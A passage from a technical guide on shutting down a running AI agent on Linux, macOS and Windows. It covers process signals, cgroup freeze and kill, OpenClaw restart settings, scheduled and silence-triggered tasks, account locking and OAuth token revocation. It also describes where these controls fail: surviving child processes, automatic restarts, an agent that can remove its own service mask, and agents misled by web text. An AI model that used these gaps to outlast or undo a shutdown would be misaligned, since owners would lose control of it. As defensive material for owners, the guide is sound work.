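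SoundGate adds negligible delay. Over twenty completed customer-service tasks, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, and at most 3.3, while a whole task took more than half a minute. It also let through every legitimate write, although the test included only twenty writes and Khan wrote both the gate and the tests.

SoundGate works only if every action passes through it. A tool can bypass it if the developer forgot to add the request for permission. On Linux, the kernel can enforce the rule by blocking all network connections except the one to SoundGate, so a tool without the request fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Local file writes need further Linux restrictions, which matter for an agent that runs shell commands because one command can delete a folder without using the network. Khan didn't build an equivalent for Windows or macOS. SoundGate also can't recall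 an action after permitting it. If SoundGate crashes, tools that follow its rules do nothing until it is running again, which is the right way for it to fail. For now, it is mainly useful to people who write or modify their own agents.

On November 3, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" for companies as part of its Falcon Guardian software. This product puts its gate on the other side of the harness, between the harness and the model. In the opening paragraph of its press release, CrowdStrike promises that a defender can end an agent where it runs, keep it from launching again and cut it off from the company network. Further down, it says that termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer where the agent is running. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development*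 (2026), the switch could block an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway at launch, but CrowdStrike had given no date for termination on the endpoint.

Such a block stalls an agent only after its current command has finished, and an agent that uses a local model or otherwise bypasses the gateway would presumably carry on. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products from Straiker, JetStream Security and others, all for organisations. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik calling such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". A household can already use Windows, macOS or Linux to end a process on the computer where it runs.

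### Asking a process to exit, and forcing it

On Linux and macOS, the owner can control a running process by sending it signals. SIGTERM requests that the program exit. The program can save its files first, but it can also ignore the request. SIGKILL ends the program without running any more of its code, and SIGSTOP pauses it until SIGCONT resumes it. A program cannot catch or ignore SIGKILL or SIGSTOP. The `kill` command sends SIGTERM by default, so the program may keep running. In the Mac's Activity Monitor, "Quit" and "Force Quit" correspond roughly to SIGTERM and SIGKILL.

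Windows has no such signals, but the same distinction applies. `taskkill` sends a close request to a program's windows, so it does nothing to a background program that has none. `taskkill /F` ends the process by force, as does "End task" in the Details tab of Task Manager.

Asking a process to exit is better than forcing it to when nothing harmful is going on, but in an emergency the request can cause a delay. When the owner stops a Linux service in the normal way, systemd sends SIGTERM and then waits, often for up to 90 seconds, before it sends SIGKILL. An agent that is emptying a mailbox can delete many messages in that time.

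Closing the terminal window where an agent was started is less reliable than either method. It sends a hang-up signal to the programs running in the window, but they can ignore it, and anything started through `nohup` or a terminal manager such as `tmux` is designed to keep running.

### Child processes and programs that multiply

When a harness runs a command, the command becomes a child process of the harness and may start children of its own. Killing a parent process doesn't kill its children. For example, if the owner kills only the harness while a command it started is deleting old files, Linux or macOS gives the orphaned command a new parent, usually process number 1, and the command keeps deleting files.

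Selecting processes by account also finds orphans, the processes whose parent has already exited, because they still run under the AI account. On Windows, `taskkill /T` instead follows the tree from parent to child. If a process in the middle of the tree has exited, its children no longer connect to the harness and the command can miss them.

Even so, killing processes one at a time can fail against a program that keeps creating them. The command that does the killing first makes a list, and any process that starts after that isn't on it. Suppose that n processes are running, that each starts λ new ones per second, and that the owner's command kills μ per second. The total then changes at the rate

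$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \lambda n - \mu$$

so the owner makes progress only while n is below μ/λ. If she can kill 1,000 per second and each process starts two others in that time, she loses once there are more than 500. The figures are invented, and few agents will multiply like this on purpose, though a script with a bug in its loop can do it by accident. A far more common case involves just two processes, a worker and a supervisor that replaces the worker whenever it exits. If the owner kills the worker first, she gets a new one.

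Freezing the processes before killing them helps in both cases. A frozen worker hasn't exited, so its supervisor usually doesn't replace it. Frozen processes also still count towards any limit on how many the account may run.

Linux has a better solution in control groups, or cgroups, which let the kernel treat a set of processes as one. A new process joins its parent's group and stays there after the parent exits. systemd puts each service in its own group. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a process can move to another group only if it has write access to the `cgroup.procs` files of the new group and of the common ancestor, which contains both the old and new groups. Root controls the common ancestor for system services, so an agent running as a system service without administrator rights can't leave its group. Writing "1" to the group's `cgroup.freeze` file freezes every process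 in the group and in any groups below it, and writing "1" to `cgroup.kill` sends them all SIGKILL.

A program can't escape `cgroup.kill` by starting new processes. The kernel marks the group before it starts killing and checks for the mark whenever a process is created, so it also kills a child that starts partway through. In an early draft of the documentation, Brauner, the kernel developer who added the file in 2021, advised anyone who needs strict guarantees to freeze the group first. The published text omits that advice, but freezing first does no harm, because the kernel can kill frozen processes.

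The closest equivalent on Windows is a job object. Child processes normally join their parent's job, and a program with the right access can end the whole job in one operation. A developer can also set the job to end automatically when the program that controls it exits. But someone has to create the job before the agent starts, and Windows has no ordinary command for ending it later. A job also excludes programs that the agent starts indirectly, for instance through Task Scheduler. Job objects are therefore mostly useful to the owner if the agent's harness already uses them. macOS has no comparable group, so she has to select processes by account and repeat the command.

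### Commands for each system

These commands assume that the agent runs under the account `aiagent` and that the owner is logged in to a different administrator account. In an emergency, the owner freezes the agent's processes, disables automatic restarts, and then kills the processes.

On Linux, for a service called `ai-harness`:

```
G=/sys/fs/cgroup/system.slice/ai-harness.service
echo 1 | sudo tee $G/cgroup.freeze
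echo 1 | sudo tee $G/cgroup.kill
cat $G/cgroup.events
sudo pkill -KILL -U aiagent
pgrep -l -U aiagent
```

The second line freezes the service and the third kills it. Freezing can take a moment, and `cgroup.events` shows `frozen 1` when it is complete. After the kill, the same file should either show `populated 0`, which means no live process is left, or no longer exist, because systemd removes empty groups. The `pkill` line then kills anything the account was running outside the service, such as a cron job, and the last line should print nothing. `cgroup.kill` requires Linux 5.14 or later. If the agent runs in a login session and not as a service, its group is `/sys/fs/cgroup/user.slice/user-1001.slice`, with 1001 replaced by the number that `id -u aiagent` prints.

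On a Mac:

```
sudo pkill -STOP -U aiagent
sudo pkill -KILL -U aiagent
pgrep -l -U aiagent
```

Running the first line a second time can catch processes that started during the first pass. The kill also logs the account out if it has a desktop open. macOS may restart a few of its own helper programs under the account, so the final list may not be empty, but it should not contain any names from the inventory.

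On Windows, in a Terminal window opened as administrator:

```
taskkill /F /T /FI "USERNAME eq aiagent"
tasklist /FI "USERNAME eq aiagent"
```

The first line kills the running processes, and the second lists any that are left. If any are listed, the owner runs the first line again. The owner can also sign the AI account out from the Users tab in Task Manager, which ends the programs in its session but not its services.

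If the agent runs under the owner's own account, these commands would also end her other programs. Instead, she has to find the harness in the process list and kill it and its child processes using its process ID. On Windows, if the ID is 4312, the command is `taskkill /F /T /PID 4312`. On Linux, `systemd-cgls` lists the processes in each control group, and the agent may be in a group of its own.

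The steps above can miss processes running in Docker or the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Docker runs software in isolated containers that it starts from its own background service, so a command inside one may have neither the harness as its parent nor the AI account as its user. `docker ps` lists the running containers, and `docker kill` followed by a container's name stops that container. On Windows, many agents run inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a small virtual machine whose processes don't appear individually in Task Manager. Running `wsl --shutdown` from the account that started the virtual machine stops everything in it.

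### Local model servers and graphics memory

The owner should kill the harness before the model server, because a harness that loses its local model may switch to a cloud model.

The model server may well keep running after the commands above. On Linux, the standard installer for Ollama, a widely used one, sets it up as a service under an account named `ollama`, so a command aimed at `aiagent` doesn't affect it. The command `sudo systemctl stop ollama` stops it. On Windows and macOS, Ollama usually runs as a small application in the owner's own session. She should quit the application, because it may restart the server if she kills only the server.

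To free memory but keep the server running for other programs, she can list the loaded models with `ollama ps` and unload one with `ollama stop` followed by its name. Both commands send requests to the server, so they won't work if it has hung.

A model often occupies most of the memory on the graphics card, and the driver usually releases that memory only when the process holding it ends, so freezing a model server doesn't free it. If graphics memory stays full after a kill, a leftover process is usually holding it. Some servers load each model in a child process, which can survive if the owner kills only the parent. On a computer with an Nvidia card, `nvidia-smi` shows which processes are using graphics memory. In Windows, the Details tab of Task Manager has an optional column for dedicated GPU memory. On Macs with Apple's own chips, the processor and graphics share memory, so Activity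 Monitor's ordinary memory figures include the model.

### What a kill cannot do

Even SIGKILL isn't always immediate, because the kernel can't safely abandon some operations, such as certain file reads, partway through. If the disk is failing or a network drive has disappeared, a killed process may stay in the process list for a long time. Linux marks such a process with a D in the status column of `ps -eo user,pid,stat,comm`, and macOS with a U. Once killed, it runs no more of its own code and can't start anything new, but the operation in progress may still complete. Sending more signals won't help. Reconnecting the drive may release the process; otherwise the owner has to reboot. On Windows, a killed process can also linger while a driver finishes its work. A Z in the status column on Linux or macOS is harmless and marks a process that has already ended but whose parent process hasn't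 yet collected its result.

Killing an agent also can't recall a request it has already sent to a mail server or a bank, or work it has handed to other programs on the computer. A document in the print queue will still print, and a mail program will keep sending what is in its outbox. If the owner suspects this, she should check these queues right after the kill, while there may still be time to cancel something.

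If the harness runs in the cloud, the owner has to stop it on the provider's web page. Khan couldn't test hosted services because they offer nothing to install and examine, so nobody outside the providers knows whether their cancel buttons leave worker threads running. His findings are still a reason for some caution, so the owner should check the affected accounts again a few minutes after the page shows that the job has stopped.

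### Freeze or kill

| | Request to exit | Freeze | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the program refuse? | Yes | No | No |
| Files it is writing | It can finish them | Incomplete until it resumes | May stay incomplete |
| Contents of its memory | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Main and graphics memory | Released | Still occupied | Released |
| Can it continue later? | No | Yes | No |

Killing a process loses whatever it had only in memory, but data it has already passed to the operating system still reaches the disk. Cutting the power can lose that data too. The greater danger is interrupting a job with several steps. An agent that was moving a folder to another disk may have copied half the files and deleted some of the originals, and the only record of how far it got may have been in its memory.

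The best reason to freeze a process is to preserve that memory, which can contain the latest instructions, the command in progress, and text from a web page that misled the agent. Much of this may not be in any log. On Linux and macOS, `sudo lsof -p` followed by the process number lists the files and network connections that a frozen process has open, which may be enough to show what it was deleting or where it was sending data. On Windows, right-clicking a process in Task Manager brings up an option to create a memory dump file, a copy of the process's memory that a specialist can search. This file may contain tokens and private messages, so it should be kept on a drive the agent can't reach and not posted in a support forum.

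Freezing has drawbacks. A frozen process keeps its locks, so if it was installing software, no other program can install anything until it resumes or is killed. An agent that resumes may also retry an action because its network connection expired. On Windows, the built-in Resource Monitor can suspend a process from its CPU tab, but an agent may have a dozen processes, and the rest keep working while the owner clicks through the list. She should therefore normally kill them straight away on Windows, even though she may learn less about what happened.

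## Preventing a restart: services, schedules and the AI account

A killed agent can be running again within seconds, usually because its service file configures the service manager to restart it whenever it exits. It can also return later, when a login item launches it at the next login, a scheduled job starts it at a set hour, or an update reinstalls its service. Another program may also start it on demand, such as a code editor extension that launches the agent if none is running. No single command disables all of these, so the owner has to disable each one, ideally while the agent's processes are frozen.

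### What happens when the owner kills OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent in Yue's case, runs as a background service called the Gateway, a single process that connects to chat channels and starts the agent's work. On Linux, its installer normally sets it up as a user service. Such a service belongs to one account, and a copy of systemd running under that account manages it. The service file in OpenClaw's *Linux app* includes these settings:

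```
StartLimitBurst=5
StartLimitIntervalSec=60
Restart=always
RestartSec=5
```

If the owner kills the Gateway, systemd waits five seconds and starts a new one, which loads the same settings and scheduled jobs. The first two lines allow at most five starts in 60 seconds. If she kills each replacement immediately, systemd starts another about every five seconds and stops after the fifth. On some installations it would never stop. The example file in OpenClaw's *Gateway runbook* doesn't set a limit, so systemd's usual default of five starts in ten seconds applies, and a service that waits five seconds between starts never reaches it.

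The command `openclaw gateway stop` works better because it goes through systemd. According to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, the command suspends the automatic restart until someone starts the service again, but the Gateway still comes back at the next login or boot. Disabling the service prevents that, though a person or program can still start it by name. Masking the service blocks those starts too, by linking its name to an empty file so that systemd has nothing to run. OpenClaw's updater doesn't update a masked service or remove the mask.

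If OpenClaw runs under her own account, she can enter:

```
systemctl --user disable openclaw-gateway.service
mv ~/.config/systemd/user/openclaw-gateway.service ~/gateway.saved
systemctl --user mask openclaw-gateway.service
systemctl --user kill --signal=KILL openclaw-gateway.service
systemctl --user is-enabled openclaw-gateway.service
```

The second line is needed because systemd stores the mask in the same folder as the service file and can't create it while a file of that name is there. The fourth line kills the Gateway by force because an orderly stop can be slow. OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision* gives a limit of 330 seconds under systemd, compared with 20 under launchd. The last line should print `masked`. The agent can write to the folder containing the mask, so any of its processes that survived the kill could remove the mask.

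OpenClaw's stop command has different effects on the three systems:

| | After `openclaw gateway stop` | What can bring the Gateway back | A lasting stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | systemd doesn't restart it | The next login or boot | Disable and mask the service |
| macOS | launchd unloads it until the next reboot | A reboot, or OpenClaw's Mac app, which can install the service itself | `openclaw gateway stop --disable`, which lasts until someone starts it again |
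| Windows | Its processes exit | The scheduled task that starts it | Disable or delete the task |

On Windows, the scheduled task is called "OpenClaw Gateway". If Windows blocked its creation during installation, OpenClaw put a launcher in the account's Startup folder instead, so the owner should check both places. Killing the Gateway by force may cause Windows to restart it, because the task is set to restart after any unsuccessful exit. Running `openclaw gateway start` enables the task again if it has been disabled.

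The owner should run these commands herself rather than ask the agent to. On a Mac, OpenClaw rejects the stop command if it comes from one of the agent's own processes. If she requests a stop in the chat and approves it, the reply "Scheduled Gateway stop" means only that the stop is scheduled. If systemd then rejects the stop, OpenClaw starts a new Gateway inside the same process.

There may also be more than one Gateway. `openclaw gateway status --deep` searches for others, including system services and leftovers from earlier installations. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* says a computer upgraded from a very old version may still have a service under the program's former name, `clawdbot-gateway`. The same page advises removing the service before deleting the program. If the program is already gone, the owner can still remove the service with `systemctl`, `launchctl` or `schtasks`.

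### Stopping, disabling and blocking a service

Stopping a service ends it now. Disabling it prevents an automatic start, and blocking it prevents any start until someone removes the block. Operating systems differ in what they mean by "disabled". In systemd, a disabled service can still start on request. In launchd and Windows, "disabled" is closer to blocked, which systemd calls "masked".

| | Stop | Prevent automatic start | Block every start |
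|---|---|---|---|
| systemd | `systemctl stop` | `systemctl disable` | `systemctl mask` |
| launchd | `launchctl bootout` | `launchctl disable` | `launchctl disable`, and move the job's file away |
| Windows service | `Stop-Service` | Startup type "Manual" | Startup type "Disabled" |
| Windows scheduled task | `Stop-ScheduledTask` | Remove its triggers | `Disable-ScheduledTask` |

The measures in the middle column are often too weak for an emergency. A companion timer can still start a disabled systemd service on a schedule, and a companion socket can start it when a program connects. A Windows service set to "Manual" starts whenever a program with sufficient rights requests it. Blocking prevents all of these starts, although a program with administrator rights, such as an updater, can still remove the block.

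For the agent that runs under the AI account `aiagent` as the Linux system service `ai-harness`, the owner enters:

```
sudo systemctl disable ai-harness.service
sudo mv /etc/systemd/system/ai-harness.service /root/
sudo systemctl mask ai-harness.service
systemctl is-enabled ai-harness.service
```

The check should again print `masked`. Root owns the folder here, so the agent can't undo the mask. These commands don't end the running service, so the owner kills it afterwards as described in the previous section.

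On a Mac, a background job has a label, written in its launchd file. If the label is `local.ai-harness`:

```
sudo launchctl disable system/local.ai-harness
sudo launchctl bootout system/local.ai-harness
sudo launchctl print-disabled system
```

The first command prevents launchd from loading the job again. The second unloads it, which is necessary because launchd can keep restarting a job it has already loaded. The third prints a list in which the job's label should appear as disabled. A job in an account's own `LaunchAgents` folder needs `gui/502/` instead of `system/`, with 502 replaced by the account's number from `id -u aiagent`.

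On Windows, in PowerShell opened as administrator:

```
Set-Service ollama -StartupType Disabled
Stop-Service ollama -Force
Disable-ScheduledTask -TaskName "OpenClaw Gateway"
Get-Service ollama | Select-Object Status, StartType
Get-ScheduledTask "OpenClaw Gateway" | Select-Object State
```

The owner should disable the service first, because Windows can restart a service that fails. The service should end up stopped, with its start type and the task's state both "Disabled". The Startup apps tab in Task Manager and the Login Items page in the Mac's System Settings show what else starts at login. Both apply mainly to the logged-in account, so the owner should also check her own account in case an installer added something there.

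### Services that run without a login

A user service on Linux normally stops when its user logs out. An administrator can change this with a setting called lingering, which starts the account's copy of systemd at boot and keeps it running whether or not anyone has logged in. Guides such as *How to Install OpenClaw on Linux with Systemd and Auto-Start* recommend lingering for servers, and OpenClaw's documentation also gives the command. An owner who followed that advice may have an agent running after every reboot, before she logs in.

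The files in `/var/lib/systemd/linger` are named after the accounts that have lingering turned on. To turn it off for `aiagent` and block that account's copy of systemd, with 1001 as the account's number, the owner enters:

```
sudo loginctl disable-linger aiagent
sudo systemctl mask user@1001.service
echo 1 | sudo tee /sys/fs/cgroup/user.slice/user-1001.slice/cgroup.kill
ls /var/lib/systemd/linger
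```

The third line kills the account's copy of systemd and the services it manages, so nothing is left to restart them. The mask is in a folder that root owns, which is safer than the agent's home folder. The last command should no longer list `aiagent`. If the owner shares her account with the agent, she should turn off lingering but skip the second and third lines, which would disrupt her session.

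macOS separates the two cases by type of job. A LaunchAgent starts when its user logs in and a LaunchDaemon starts at boot, as OliveTin's *macOS Service (launchd)* explains for an unrelated program. On Windows, services don't need a login, and neither do scheduled tasks set to "Run whether user is logged on or not".

### Schedules inside and outside the agent

Many agents have their own scheduler, and its jobs don't appear in the operating system's lists. OpenClaw's scheduler runs inside the Gateway and saves its jobs to disk, so killing the Gateway stops the schedule, but starting it again resumes it. Jobs that came due while the Gateway was off may run late. According to the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1*, work missed during a restart can return, but completed jobs do not. An owner who starts the Gateway just to see what was scheduled could therefore set off the job she was worried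 about.

She can avoid this by turning off the scheduler before the Gateway starts. *Automation & Integrations*, an unofficial guide, gives the setting as `cron.enabled: false` and lists a separate setting, `skipMissedJobs`, that keeps recurring jobs from making up runs they missed. Turning off the scheduler also stops the heartbeat, a turn every 30 minutes by default in which the agent looks for something to do. It doesn't stop manual requests or work triggered by events. For example, OpenClaw's optional mail watcher starts a restricted agent when a message arrives from an approved sender. The owner has to turn off such watchers separately.

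While the agent still works normally, `openclaw automations list --all` shows every job, including disabled ones, and `openclaw automations disable` followed by a job's ID turns one off. The list is worth copying into the paper inventory.

Agents differ in how they treat a job that was interrupted when the agent was killed. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, the scheduler in Hermes, another agent, sets the time of a recurring job's next run before starting the current one. A crash partway through therefore doesn't make the job run again at every restart, which matters if the job caused the damage.

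Some schedules are set outside the agent. On Linux and macOS, cron is the traditional scheduler, and `sudo crontab -l -u aiagent` lists the AI account's jobs. The owner can save a copy, then delete them with `sudo crontab -r -u aiagent`. `systemctl list-timers --all` shows systemd's timers. She should also check her own account and root's for any jobs that run the agent.

Commands run on the computer cannot stop a schedule held by the provider. Anthropic lists three kinds of scheduled task for its coding agent, Claude Code. Cloud routines run even when the computer is off, desktop tasks run on the computer and survive a restart, and `/loop` jobs need an open session, although resuming a session usually restores them. The owner has to pause cloud routines on Anthropic's website, and she should do so before reconnecting any program that gives them access to her computer.

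### Tasks triggered by the agent's silence

Some tasks start because the agent has stopped. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Writing about laboratories that test AI systems, Lu concludes that testers must disable such a task before they stop the agent. If the agent provides a service that has to continue, something else must take over first.

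The same arrangement exists on home computers, usually for innocent reasons. A common version is a cron job that checks every five minutes whether the agent is running and starts it if not. The second OpenClaw that commenters recommended to Yue could do the same, especially from another computer. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* also describes a type of job called `on-exit`, which runs once when a particular command ends. If the owner kills that command but leaves the Gateway running, the job will start. Typing `/stop` in the chat can also run a script, because OpenClaw lets users attach scripts to that command.

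Freezing the agent silences it just as killing does, so the usual emergency order needs an exception here. If the agent signals every s seconds and the task starts after T seconds of silence, the time left after a freeze is between

$$T - s \quad \text{and} \quad T$$

depending on when the last signal went out. With a signal every minute and a limit of three minutes, the owner has between two and three minutes. A stop script can disable the task in much less time than that, but someone looking through unfamiliar settings probably can't. If the task itself runs under the AI account, freezing the whole account also freezes the task. A systemd timer, another computer or an online monitoring service keeps counting.

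She should therefore look for these tasks while preparing the computer. On Linux, this command shows what systemd does when a service stops or falls silent:

```
systemctl show ai-harness.service -p Restart -p WatchdogUSec \
  -p OnFailure -p OnSuccess -p ExecStopPost -p TriggeredBy
```

`WatchdogUSec` is how long the service can go without signalling systemd before systemd treats it as hung, and zero or `infinity` means no limit. `OnFailure` and `OnSuccess` list other services that start when this one fails or finishes successfully, `ExecStopPost` lists commands that run after it stops, and `TriggeredBy` lists any timer or socket that can start it. On any system, searching the scheduled jobs and their scripts for the agent's name can reveal home-made watchdogs.

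The stop script should start by disabling each task found this way, before the freeze. Harmless tasks, such as one that only emails the owner to say that the agent is down, can stay enabled. If the agent is deleting files and the owner doesn't know whether there is a silence-triggered task, she should still stop the agent, because the damage is certain and the task might not exist.

### Disabling the AI account

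Disabling the AI account blocks the agent's remaining ways to log in. On Linux, locking the password isn't enough, because SSH, the standard way to log in over a network, also accepts a key file, which may keep working after the lock. Disabling the account doesn't end sessions that are already open, because the system usually checks the account only at login.

- On Linux, `sudo usermod --lock --expiredate 1 aiagent` locks the password and sets the account's expiry date to January 2, 1970, which normally blocks logins by key as well. `sudo loginctl terminate-user aiagent` then ends any open sessions. To check, `sudo chage -l aiagent` should show the 1970 date, and `loginctl list-sessions` should not show the account.
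- On a Mac, `sudo pwpolicy -u aiagent -disableuser` disables the account. The owner should also remove it from the Remote Login list in the Sharing settings, or turn Remote Login off, and kill whatever the account is still running. To check, she can try to log in to it, which should fail even with the right password.
- On Windows, `Disable-LocalUser aiagent` in an administrator's PowerShell disables the account, and "Sign off" (or "Disconnect" followed by "Sign off") in Task Manager's Users tab ends its session. `Get-LocalUser aiagent` should show `False` under "Enabled".

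A disabled account can still run services on Linux and macOS. When systemd starts a service with the line `User=aiagent`, it normally switches to that account without logging in, so the account's expiry date has no effect. launchd jobs can work similarly. Windows logs an ordinary account in to start a service under it, so the start fails if the account is disabled, but a service that is already running continues. On all three systems, the owner should disable the services as well as the account.

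She should not delete the AI account yet. Its files may show what happened, and deleting the account could leave files without an owner. On Linux, a new account might later get the same user ID and become the owner of those files.

If the agent runs under the owner's account, she can't use any of this without locking herself out. She has to find and disable the agent's services and scheduled jobs one by one instead.

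### Microsoft's, Apple's and browser makers' switches

A vendor's switch turns off only that vendor's AI features. Turning off Apple Intelligence, for instance, doesn't stop OpenClaw. These switches are still worth using because they are easy to find and reverse.

The Windows setting "Experimental agentic features" controls the agent accounts and workspaces described earlier. According to Microsoft, the setting itself contains no AI. Turning it off stops Windows from creating those accounts and workspaces and limits agents' access to the six personal folders. It doesn't uninstall Copilot or affect an agent that the owner installed under her own account. An administrator can turn the setting off for the whole computer in Settings > System > AI Components.

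Brink, in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, gives the registry value behind the switch, which allows a check from the command line:

```
reg query HKLM\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Services\IsoEnvBroker /v Enabled
```

A result of `0x0` means off. Microsoft could change where the value is stored as the preview develops, so the Settings page is more reliable if the two differ.

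Microsoft documented three problems with the feature. Windows won't go to sleep while Copilot has an active conversation, so a computer that its owner believes is asleep may be awake with an agent at work. The second problem is the shutdown warning mentioned earlier. Closing the conversation, or right-clicking Copilot's icon near the clock and choosing "Quit", resolves both. The owner should do this before changing the setting, since Microsoft doesn't promise that turning the setting off ends an ongoing conversation. The third problem affects companies that manage their computers with Intune and its Endpoint Privilege Management. Profiles for agent accounts, typically with names ending in `_$`, can remain in `C:\Users` after Copilot closes. They are a cleanup problem and don't mean that an agent is still running.

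On most Windows 11 computers, Copilot is an ordinary app that the owner can remove under Installed apps in Settings. Agents on the taskbar are a separate feature. Windows Latest reported in April 2026 that they had reached the last stage of public testing and that Microsoft would not turn them on automatically. The first of these agents came with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, so removing only the Copilot app may leave them in place.

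On a Mac, the switch for Apple Intelligence is in System Settings under Apple Intelligence & Siri. The ChatGPT extension has its own switch on the same page. A parent can also restrict these features through Screen Time, which prevents a child from turning them back on.

Browsers need two checks, one for built-in AI features and one for background running. Chrome has settings for Gemini, Edge has settings for Copilot, and Firefox has a single control that blocks its AI enhancements. The menus change often, so searching the browser's settings for "AI" is usually quicker than following directions. Chrome and Edge can keep extensions and apps running after the last window closes, and Edge can start some of its processes at login, so an agent in a browser extension may be active with no browser window open. The owner should turn off background running, remove the extension, and check her other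 computers for it, because browser sync can copy extensions between them.

### AI-removal scripts

RemoveWindowsAI, a free script by a developer who goes by zoicware, tries to remove all of Windows' AI features at once. According to PC Gamer, it disables Copilot, Recall, the AI features in Paint and several other features, deletes their files, and installs a custom update package to prevent Windows Update from restoring them. It can't disable Gaming Copilot or OneDrive's AI features, but its author gives instructions for disabling those manually.

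Such a script can help because Microsoft's AI features are spread over many settings pages and updates can bring them back. One user in the discussion below Brink's guide has scheduled RemoveWindowsAI to run after every Windows update on all his computers. That may be convenient, but it lets a program with administrator rights change the operating system unattended. If the program downloads its latest version each time, whoever controls the download can also control those computers.

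PC Gamer's writer, who says he is no security expert, warns that the script could affect other parts of Windows. The concern is reasonable because Windows updates and repair tools depend on certain components. If a script has removed them, an update may fail, or a repair may put them back. The script also disables Voice Access, which some people with disabilities use to control the whole computer.

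The script does little to shut off an agent, because it targets Microsoft's features and would leave OpenClaw, its service and its scheduled jobs untouched. An emergency is also a bad time to alter the system the owner needs for recovery. If she dislikes the built-in AI features, she should start with the switches in Settings and uninstall the apps she can. If she still wants the script, she should read it first, back up the full disk, and run a saved copy by hand, choosing only the removals she needs.

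## Revoking the files, tokens and keys the AI was given

After the owner has ended the agent's processes, blocked its services and disabled its account, some of the access she gave it may still work. How she revokes that access depends on whether her operating system or an online service enforces it. The operating system enforces folder access, screen recording and similar permissions, which she can revoke at the computer in a few minutes. Online services enforce the rest. A mail provider, for example, accepts a valid token from any computer, so no change to her own machine can cancel it.

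If the user is short of time, revoking access to remote services comes first, because anyone with a copy of a token can use it without the agent. Local permissions are less urgent because an agent that isn't running can't use them.

### Permissions on the computer

The owner should kill the agent's processes before changing any permissions. Operating systems generally check permissions when a program opens a file, not each time it reads from the file, so a process that already has a document open can keep reading it after the owner revokes access to the folder.

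On Linux, these commands close the shared work folder `/srv/agent` to the AI account:

```
sudo chown root:root /srv/agent
sudo chmod 700 /srv/agent
sudo -u aiagent ls /srv/agent
```

The last line should print "Permission denied". She only has to change the top folder, because the agent can't reach the files below without passing through it. Leaving those files alone also preserves the record of which account owns them. On a Mac, the group is `wheel` instead of `root`, and she should also run `sudo chmod -N` on the folder to clear any separate access list. On Windows, she removes the AI account under the Security tab of the folder's Properties. The Effective Access tab under "Advanced" will show whether the account still has access through a group such as Users.

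If the agent ran under her own account, there is no separate folder permission to remove. Permissions for the screen, keyboard and microphone work differently on each system:

- On a Mac, Privacy & Security in System Settings has a list for each permission. The ones to check are Full Disk Access, Files & Folders, Screen & System Audio Recording, Input Monitoring, Microphone, and Accessibility, which lets a program click and type. A command-line agent may not appear under its own name, because macOS often attributes its requests to the program that launched it. The entry to turn off may therefore be Terminal or a code editor. For an agent that is an app, `tccutil reset All` followed by the app's identifier makes macOS forget her earlier answers, so the app has to ask again.
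- On Windows, the Microphone page under Privacy & security has one switch for all ordinary desktop programs and shows when each last used the microphone. These programs have generally needed no permission to capture the screen or send clicks to other programs in the same session, so the owner has to end the agent or move it to a separate session.
- On Linux, `echo $XDG_SESSION_TYPE` shows which display system the desktop uses. Under `x11`, any program connected to the display can usually read the screen and type. Under `wayland`, the desktop asks first and may remember the answer, and `flatpak permissions` lists many of the remembered answers. The command `id aiagent` shows whether the account belongs to groups such as `input` or `audio`, which give direct access to devices. `sudo gpasswd -d aiagent input` removes it from one.

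Revoking access to a folder doesn't affect copies the agent has already made. It may have saved them in its own home folder, which the owner can search, or uploaded them, in which case she can't get them back.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Suppose the owner wants an agent to read her mail. If she gave it her mail password, it could do everything she can, including changing the password. OAuth, the standard most large services use for this, lets her give access without sharing the password. The agent's software sends her to the provider's own login page, where she logs in, sees what access the agent is requesting and agrees. The provider then issues two strings to the agent's software.

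The harness sends the first string, the access token, with every request, and the mail service checks it before responding. This token usually expires soon, often after about an hour. The harness sends the second string, the refresh token, only to the server that issues tokens. The refresh token can last for months or until someone revokes it. *Walnut* (2020), a paper on automation services, describes how tokens are renewed. When the access token has expired, the service returns error 401, "unauthorized". The harness then sends its tokens to the issuing server and gets a new pair.

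This arrangement limits the damage from a stolen access token, but it leaves the owner with two tokens to revoke. The refresh token matters more, because the agent can keep getting new access tokens as long as the refresh token works. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that an agent's long tasks may outlive its first access token, so agents need a way to renew it.

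One agent can also have many grants. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, uses OAuth between the agent and a connector. The connector then has to log in to the service behind it, and according to South, MCP hadn't fully standardised that second login as of October 2025. One mailbox may therefore have two grants, and revoking the agent's access to the connector may not revoke the connector's access to the mail.

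SC Media's *Okta: Let's collaborate, not compete, on agentic AI security* describes a September 2026 demonstration in which a presenter connected one Claude Code agent to her Atlassian, GitHub and Slack accounts by logging in to each. Someone who connected an agent this way would normally have to revoke its access at each service separately.

### What the revocation standard requires

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), usually known as RFC 7009, sets out a standard way to cancel tokens. The client, here the agent's harness, sends the token to a revocation address at the issuer. The issuer checks that the token belongs to that client and then invalidates it.

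| Situation | Rule in RFC 7009 | Consequence for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a refresh token | The issuer must support it | The agent can't use it to get new access tokens |
| Revoking an access token | The issuer should support it | Some issuers don't, and the token works until it expires |
| Access tokens from the same grant as a revoked refresh token | The issuer should invalidate them too, if it supports that | The last access token may outlive the refresh token |
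| The refresh token behind a revoked access token | The issuer may revoke it | The agent may simply get a new access token |
| Timing | Immediate, though some servers may learn of it late | A short delay is possible |
| Reply 200 (success) | The token is revoked, or was invalid to begin with | Weak evidence |
| Reply 503 (unavailable) | The client must assume the token still exists | Try again |

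A 200 reply is weak evidence that a token was revoked, because a script that sends a mistyped token can get the same reply while the real token keeps working.

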